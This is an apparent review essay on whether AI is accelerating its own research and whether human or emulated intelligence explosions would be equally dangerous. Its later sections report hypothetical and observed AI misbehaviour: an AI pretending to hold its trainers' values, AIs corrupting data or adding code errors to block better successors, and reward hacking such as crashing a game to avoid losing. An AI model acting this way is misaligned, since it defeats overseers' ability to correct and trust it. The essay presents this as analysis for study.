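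METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in the pace of progress rather than all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2.

Readers cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other things, and said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that conclusion is hard to assess without the withheld details.

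Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

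### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic's models may have improved faster for reasons that have little to do with AI systems doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering at that time, and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around then on three of its four measures of ability. Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025, which may be because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

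METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast. This is harder to accept without seeing the evidence, because OpenAI's history suggests that the pace can double and stay high without AI systems helping with the research.

Computing power is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. But researchers also need computers to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become faster, their company has good reason to give them more computing power. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

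Even then, AI may be the indirect cause if it sped up the researchers and the company bought more computers to keep up with them. The separation is still useful for predicting an explosion, since a company can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can build a data centre.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help people more on at least one research task. However, the experiment had no group working without AI, and the task was unusually easy to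 score.

### What AI contributes to the research

Anthropic reported that its contributors added 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021 to 2024, and eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated that eight times as much code might mean about 2.5 times as much research, though some colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula puts their total output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. Kwa lowered this figure to allow for such problems as AI-written code that may be longer than it needs to be or do things nobody would have bothered to program before.

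Ajeya Cotra, also of METR but writing independently, worked backwards from the doubling in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
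2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not grow any faster than before, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it keeps growing. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

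Cotra draws a comparison with a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a mild version of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, with human minds. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

Such reports are weak support. In an early-2025 METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Cotra also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so Cotra's figure would be too high if nostalgebraist or Tadepalli is right. The figure does not necessarily contradict Kwa's lower estimate, which covers only coding tools and an earlier period.

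All these estimates treat AI as extra research labour. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In October, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". AI was doing a great deal of the programming, but people still supplied much of the judgement.

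These records do not show how the models think. A model might write a program in a way no human programmer would, and the company would still count the lines the same way. But people can run the program and measure whether it works, and the gains so far do not seem to depend on ideas people cannot understand.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The data cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

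The unit is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity previously fell by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14% a year.

The curve does not show why this happened. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but favors it unless a better one emerges. Future models should help to settle the matter, because a backlog of human research would produce a one-off fall in loss, while a strengthening feedback loop would keep loss falling quickly.

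Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore does not mean that models are gaining ability seven times as fast.

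### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In Yudkowsky's terms, this might mean that each improvement leads to a further one only a tenth to a fifth as large. Together, the further improvements would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. Even with fully autonomous AI research, successive gains would shrink toward zero if the feedback loop stayed that weak, although progress from other sources could continue.

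Naam's main reasons concern the difficulty of research. He argues that AI systems are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the tests they do so well on, and impressive gains on those tests bring sharply diminishing returns elsewhere. Good ideas also become harder to find, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and thought OpenAI's data showed how weak the loop was.

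Of Naam's arguments, the one about acceleration has held up worst. Naam published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's release of its loss data. A doubling is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no acceleration, though it is not a runaway process. The argument about resources is stronger, and Cotra accepts its premise that sustaining a faster pace takes ever more labour. Naam and Cotra disagree about whether better AI can supply that labour quickly enough.

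Tom Davidson, who has modelled such loops, takes a position between them. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he asks how strongly improvements in AI increase research labour, how strongly that labour increases total research effort, and how strongly that effort improves AI. METR's results suggest that AI adds much more labour than he had thought. Progress has already roughly doubled, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour almost useless, but a shortage could still become serious later.

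Davidson therefore now expects full automation of AI research to come sooner, but thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and does not think society could cope with that pace.

Naam has similar doubts about his own conclusion, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His reasons for that conclusion do not depend on machines being unlike people, because diminishing returns would also limit human researchers who could copy themselves or think ten times as fast. Cotra's reasons for expecting faster progress do not depend on a difference in kind either.

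### Who is improving whom

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is when people and companies are part of the process. At Anthropic, people still set the goals and provide much of the research judgement, AI systems write code, and the company buys the computers. No single model improves itself. If anything does, it is the whole company, much as Chollet describes a civilisation improving itself with better tools.

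The word matters for control but not for the growth equations, which depend only on how much research gets done. While the loop needs people, they can slow it by declining to approve the next step, and their working speed limits how short each round can be. Both limits weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which suggests that Kaplan doesn't consider people certain to remain an essential part of the process.

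Salvaggio's doubt about checkable tasks is closer than Naam's argument to a claim that human and machine minds differ in kind. If current training could never produce research judgement, people would have something these machines lacked, and running more copies of them, or running them faster, would not make up for it. But that would be a reason to expect no explosion from today's methods rather than to fear minds beyond human understanding.

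### Forecasts

Forecasts are weaker evidence because they mostly interpret the same records. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so their forecast does little to confirm that estimate.

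The researcher Ege Erdil gave longer timelines in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Patel published. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

Recent forecasts have changed quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, but research judgement may well be harder to automate than coding.

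Both the AI Futures Project and Erdil define their milestones by comparison with human work. An AI could replace the best researchers by doing the same work at lower cost and in greater numbers, without thinking anything those researchers could not follow. Erdil's longer estimate is only partly reassuring, since it still includes a one in five chance of an explosion within about two years.

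## Whether a human intelligence explosion would be as worrying

AI that could replace the best human researchers would be dangerous even if it thought exactly as they do. This suggests that people should worry just as much about an explosion of human intelligence. The parity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligence explosion is dangerous because some agents gain power faster than everyone else can respond.
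2. Agents could do this whatever they were made of.
3. An equally fast explosion of human intelligence would therefore be equally dangerous.

The second premise is hard to deny, because some people have gained overwhelming power over others who had the same kind of brain. Tasmania had the simplest technology of the inhabited regions that Kremer compared. British settlers arrived there in 1803 with guns, ships and steady reinforcements, and violence and disease killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians within about thirty years.

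The first premise is weaker, because the danger depends on more than speed. Two groups could gain the same power at the same rate and use it very differently.

The conclusion also applies only to a human explosion that is equally fast. A round of genetic improvement takes about 25 years, while a round of software improvement might take months. If a human explosion that fast were as dangerous as an artificial one but a hundred times less likely, it would deserve about a hundredth of the worry.

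### Four cases compared

The table shows how five sources of danger apply to four kinds of explosion. "AI that thinks like people" means a system that reasons and learns as people do but is not a copy of any particular person.

| | Speed | Concentrated power | Differing goals | No need of other people | Mass copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow human amplification | Low | Low if many people have access | Usual human range | Low | None |
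| Fast brain emulations | High | High | Human at first, then uncertain | High once robots can maintain the computers | Yes |
| AI that thinks like people | High | High | Depends on training | High once robots can maintain the computers | Yes |
| AI that does not think like people | High | High | Depends on training, and may be stranger | High once robots can maintain the computers | Yes |

Amplified people differ from minds that run as software in four of the five columns. The two kinds of AI differ only in the goals column, and perhaps not by much, since a machine that reasons like a person could still have goals that no person has.

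Children with edited genes would take more than twenty years to become researchers, so governments could see how the first ones turned out. Governments would not have that time with emulations running at a thousand times human speed. If a parliament took six months to pass a law about them, the emulations would experience 500 years.

Emulations might not be fast, though. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* is a forum post about the danger from a "supercolony" of copied human emulations. One commenter objects that the first machines to match human intelligence might, for decades, run fifty times slower than people, taking seven weeks to do a day's thinking. Emulations could still be that slow, but today's language models already write much faster than people do.

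Fast growth concentrates power because it turns a small lead into a large one. When economies double every 15 years, a country six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 2% larger. If they doubled every month, as in Hanson's scenario of emulated workers, the same six-month lead would make it 64 times as large. Amplification could also concentrate power if one government restricted it to a chosen few, but their advantage would take decades to build.

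Ambitious people have always needed others who may refuse to help, as a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will collect taxes. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows why this matters by replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument for AI catastrophe. Large companies can do far more than any individual, seek power, and have goals that differ from human welfare, yet hardly anyone expects them to exterminate humanity. Grace concludes that anyone who makes the argument about AI has to identify a relevant difference between AI systems and companies.

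One likely difference is that companies consist of people, who can object, resign or tell a journalist. A company could lose this protection by replacing its staff with AI systems or with emulations of its founder. Software minds would still need people to supply chips and electricity until robots could do this work, but they might be able to pay or deceive those people.

### Many copies of one person

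An emulation begins with a known person's goals, but Shulman (2010) gives a reason why this might not be reassuring. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, he defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and he thinks competition would favour such groups.

Suppose an operator saves an emulation when it is rested and working at its best. For each short job, the operator starts a fresh copy from that saved state and deletes it afterward. No copy gets tired or bored, which Shulman thinks could multiply output several times. The operator could also try different kinds of teaching, or simulated drugs and brain surgery, on thousands of copies, then keep the best performers and delete the rest. Most people would try to escape such an arrangement, but members of a superorganism would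 accept it.

In an unregulated market, people would keep copying emulations until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of running it. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let the superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

Few people may be willing to live this way, but some probably are. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might see deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death.

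Copying makes it almost irrelevant how rare such people are. If only one person in a million were willing, that person could be copied to supply a billion workers. Copying can also turn one person who is not decent into the majority, which undermines the usual reassurance about human minds, that most people are decent and restrain the few who are not.

It could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, who would each have a 90% chance of dying. But a superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built enough computers, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

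A government could staff its army and police with billions of emulated copies of one loyal person, and replace each copy before its opinions had time to change. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that this could support a permanent tyranny, but could also enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two rival powers could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's territory and then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that nobody brought military secrets home. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

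Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Teams share more values than nations do, and even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. Copies that exist only briefly also cannot become specialists. If workers adapt to different tasks, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains with less effort. An emulation could even agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

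This is a good reply to the prediction that market competition would lead to a single superorganism that ran the world, but it is weaker against the danger of tyranny. A police force needs obedience more than innovation, and a dictator might accept some inefficiency in return for officers who never disobey.

### Conflicts between generations

Hanson comes closest to defending the parity argument. In 2012 he commented on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about the dangers of superintelligent AI. He takes a passage about machines that surpass us and might destroy us incidentally, and replaces the machines with "descendants". The worry still makes sense after this change, and he concludes that it matters little "if our descendants are machines or biological meat".

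Hanson bases this on three historical trends. Human power has grown, its growth has accelerated, and people's values have changed faster when their power grew faster. If lifespans stay the same, each generation lives to see larger changes in power and values. Older people then have to share the world with younger people who are more powerful and have different values. Parents have always responded by trying to teach their children their own values, with modest success.

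Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI progress to slow down until researchers knew how to give AI stable and desirable goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism" because someone would have to stop every team in the world from creating minds with unapproved values. He doubts anyone could do it and fears the concentration of power needed to try, though he grants that it belongs among the options.

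One person replying to the comment points out that we can call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon our "child" without being obliged to treat it as one. Another commenter argues that generations usually disagree about things like religion, rarely about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers, and that children seldom have both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents.

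Human families also have protections that slow amplification would preserve but an AI explosion might lack. Children spend years depending on their parents, most people love their relatives, and by the time one generation takes over, the previous one has had decades to save money and make laws.

The number of generations matters too. Suppose each generation of software minds takes three months and differs from the last only as much as children differ from their parents. In 25 years there would be 100 generations. A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, long enough for slavery to go from a normal part of life to a crime almost everywhere. That change was for the better, but people in 500 BC had no way of ensuring that it would be. Someone alive during an explosion might have to live under values as foreign to them as ours would have been to people then. This would be the ordinary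 kind of conflict that Hanson describes, unfolding a hundred times faster.

### Rights and a shared culture

Deutsch also writes that fears of rogue AGIs resemble older fears that rebellious youths would abandon their culture's values. He argues that an AGI forced to pursue somebody else's goal would be like a slave and would have a right to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. He therefore expects AGIs to be safer if they have full rights and membership in an open society.

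Some AGIs would still be criminals, as some humans are, but Deutsch thinks the law could deal with them. A court could fine an AGI, which would leave it with less computing power. An AGI that copied itself to escape punishment would have to share its possessions with the copy. Deutsch compares such an AGI to a gangster who sends subordinates to commit crimes and take the blame, a problem the law can already handle.

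But a fine works only while somebody can enforce it. The law works among people partly because criminals are few and think about as fast as the police. If AGIs became as numerous and fast as the growth models allow, humans would have to rely on law-abiding AGIs to restrain the others. That might work, as it does among people, but only if most AGIs shared our values.

Deutsch expects them to, because people in an open society have no inherent tendency to violence. But most human children feel affection, shame and sympathy before anyone explains morality to them, and the few who grow up without sympathy can be dangerous even in a kind family. Legal rights alone would not give an AGI these feelings, though it might have them if its designers reproduced them or if it learned them from human writing.

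He also argues that a mind obsessed with one goal would be bad at solving unexpected problems. His evidence is that people invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years in prehistory, when he thinks societies trained their members never to try anything new. The comparison is loose, because those societies suppressed new ideas of every kind, while an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would use any idea that led to more of them.

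Deutsch accepts that human and artificial minds would be equally dangerous, and takes this as a reason for calm. The parity argument is compatible with his calm because it does not establish how dangerous either would be. But the dangerous people we have coped with so far could not copy themselves or do a year's thinking in a morning.

### Cleverer people as a protection

Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger from AI. One of his arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) is a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer.

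He admits that this is not a proof. A less intelligent humanity might never have been able to build dangerous AI, so lowering intelligence would not obviously increase the risk. The present level might also be safer than a slightly higher one simply because our laws and institutions developed around people as they are.

He argues more convincingly that causing a disaster usually takes less understanding than preventing one. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build powerful AI can also rely on trial and error, because most of their failures are harmless, but people trying to make it safe may not get a second chance. Being better at working things out in advance should therefore help people make AI safe more than it helps them build it recklessly.

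Benson-Tilsen also expects social effects. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the risk of using AI to do it. Cleverer heads of AI companies might find the danger harder to ignore. And if amplification were widely available, the majority would become better at restraining a reckless minority.

The obvious objection is that many of the cleverer people would work on building AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as valid, and has also collected other reasons why amplification might increase the risk:

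- Research on AI may depend more on difficult ideas than regulation does, so cleverer people would speed up the research more.
- Work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so it would gain more from a large number of moderately clever recruits.
- Intelligence might rise without wisdom. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.
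- The first people to use the technology might be unusually willing to break rules, and might form a close community with a great deal of power.

Nobody can confidently add up these effects. The point about recruits is worrying because AI companies offer high salaries and prestige, and embryo selection would produce many somewhat cleverer people long before it produced any extraordinary ones. But these dangers come from AI that amplified people might build, rather than from the amplified people themselves.

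Amplified people would probably not gain enough power to be a comparable danger on their own. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. A person twice as clever would also have to buy the same technology as everyone else. These points may not hold for IQs far above any that exist, but they suggest that a moderately amplified generation would live much as we do.

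### Whether intelligence restrains goals

The goals column of the table would matter less if very intelligent minds all came to want good things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For example, weak and strong chess programs all have the same goal of winning.

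The orthogonality thesis applies to people as well as machines, and some highly intelligent people have had terrible goals. But human goals do not vary as widely as the thesis allows. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as observing that a member of an intelligent social species might feel loyalty to its group or care about its reputation, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". On this view, we can expect better goals from people because of their shared evolutionary history, not their intelligence.

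The same essay warns against treating what is possible as likely. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that only wants to count grains of sand, but this does not show that anyone will build one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes the strong thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary freely in any given environment, from the weak thesis, that almost any combination of the two could exist in some environment.

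To be harmful, a goal also has to give an AI a reason to harm people. Bostrom and others argue that almost any goal would, because survival, resources and greater ability help with nearly everything. Grace replies that taking over the universe would also help a person find romance if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that nobody considers it. Whether an AI would consider it depends on how easily it could succeed. Speed and copying would both make success easier, which is another reason those columns matter.

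*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence always comes with values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values shape its intelligence from the start. This is a fair point about animals, but it does not show that an organism's values will be good for others. A wasp that lays its eggs in living caterpillars has values in this sense, but acting on them harms the caterpillars. Moreover, current AI systems get their abilities from training rather than evolution, and training may connect ability and values differently or hardly at all.

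### Two meanings of intelligence

A more ambitious objection is that the usual argument for AI catastrophe relies on an ambiguity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense.

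Intelligence in the first premise is general, the ability to do everything human minds can do, only better. In the second premise it is instrumental, the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent agent could also think about its goals and change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

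Müller and Cannon also consider an AI with only instrumental intelligence. Chess and Go programs already outplay every human, but they have no information about the world outside the board. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could act outside its game and threaten humanity. They still think purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a superintelligence could think about its goals but would rarely change them. Suppose an AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is its present goal, so it chooses whichever would lead to more paperclips, and nearly always keeps the goal it has.

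A paperclip-maximizing AI would change its goal in some unusual situations. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the first one's program and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the first AI obeys, the stronger one will make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them. The first AI therefore rewrites its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips. This is a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis, because a highly intelligent agent in that environment would not keep its original goal. It does not refute the weak thesis, and it offers people little reassurance, because they would have to be stronger than the AI to make such a threat.

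Müller and Cannon also ask why an AI that can work out that it should not let anyone switch it off could never work out that killing people is bad. Häggström replies that it could consider the idea and reject it. More intelligence makes false beliefs less likely, and if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is false as long as the number of wins stays the same.

This reply depends on there being no moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them. Häggström leaves open whether such truths exist. A superintelligence might discover them and become good, or it might understand a moral rule without caring about it, just as an atheist can count how many of the Ten Commandments someone has broken.

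Häggström is right about an agent with one clear and fixed goal. People don't have such a goal, and he suggests that we change our minds about what to live for partly because we don't know what we ultimately want. Language models may be more like people. Whatever goals they have come from training on human text and many different tasks, not from a final goal written in by their developers. Such a system might well revise its goals when it thinks about them, as Müller and Cannon expect, but nobody knows what it would choose. Human reflection has produced both the abolition of slavery and some murderous ideologies.

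Training on human material could also make AI goals fairly similar to ours. Grace points out that people disagree about values even after long reflection, so there must be a range of acceptable goals. AI systems have learned what human faces look like so well that they almost never draw one without a nose. If they learned values equally well, their goals might fall within the range in which people already differ. Grace recognises a serious exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

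If that exception could be ruled out, AI that learned human values would pose the same remaining problem as emulations. Its goals would be acceptable by human standards, but it could still be fast, numerous and independent of people. The parity argument would then hold for emulations and AI, but not for slow amplification.

### Whether an AI would fear its successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems have the same reasons as people to fear more capable AI. A more capable AI could have any goals, most goals make power useful, and it is hard to give an AI the goals one wants. None of these reasons depends on the creator being human, so an AI that could build a more capable successor might refuse to do so.

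Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If an AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will want to maximise its own output and will compete for the same steel. Even if the two shared the same measure of success, they might learn to value different things in training. An AI that makes paperclips by bending metal might come to value the bending itself. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead, which the first AI would regard as a failure.

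Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. They trained one to open chests in a simulated world where each chest needed a key and there were always more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although half were useless.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the right goals. In three of the six possible orders, the AI learns to give its successors the right goals before it recognises the danger, so it never has a reason to stop. But those orders would be likely only if setting an AI's goals were easier than recognising the danger, and in that case people could probably set them too. Salib thinks AI will most likely recognise the danger first and learn to set a successor's goals last, because most people can understand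 the danger, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

One objection is that many improvements do not create a rival. An AI could get faster processors, more memory, better information about the world or specialised tools without changing its goals. It could also make copies of itself that work on one task and are then deleted, much as in Shulman's superorganisms. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would be competitors, that building better processors is slow and easy to notice, and that even a large increase in speed might change a mind's priorities.

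His reply holds for some improvements, but making software more efficient is one of the safer ones and might be enough for a labour explosion. An AI that cared about a result, regardless of who achieved it, would have little to fear from copies that cared about the same result.

People also create more capable successors without much fear. Parents often hope their children will be cleverer than they are, and some pay for embryo selection to make it more likely. They want their children to do well for the children's own sake, and by the time the children are more powerful, the parents are usually old. Whether an AI would feel the same about its successors depends on its goals.

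An intelligence explosion may not depend on what AI systems want, because companies order the improvements and already use AI to help make them. Salib's prediction could still be right, since it is about AI that could improve itself and is free to refuse. He suggests that such systems might even corrupt data and add errors to code to stop people from building better AI. That could delay an explosion, but people who had lost that much control of their AI systems would already be in serious trouble.

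### How little anyone knows about AI goals

All these arguments would be easier to settle if researchers could find out what goals an AI system has. Salib explains that the goals an AI learns in training depend on billions of numbers inside it, and that in 2024 nobody knew how to work out the goals from those numbers. Knowing what the developers rewarded is not enough to identify them either. In one of Salib's examples, designers penalised AI systems for getting killed in video games, hoping they would learn to play well. The systems learned to crash the game when they were about to lose.

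Good behaviour is not conclusive either. An AI might only be pretending to have the values its trainers want, the exception Grace recognises. It might also be unable to do serious harm, which would make it safe for now whatever its goals, but that safety disappears as AI becomes more capable.

People know far more about human goals than about an AI's. Before emulating a volunteer, a company could talk to the volunteer's friends and look at forty years of their behaviour. An amplified child would grow up among people who could get to know them. This knowledge is the best reason to worry less about a human explosion than about an equally fast artificial one.

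This is not completely reassuring, because nearly everything we know about human behaviour comes from people with limited power. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* observes that hardly any capable and methodical person has ever tried to kill all of humanity. Others reply that some have tried to wipe out a particular group and a few have succeeded. Many more people may have been harmless only because they lacked the means, and the same could be true of an AI system that has behaved well so far.
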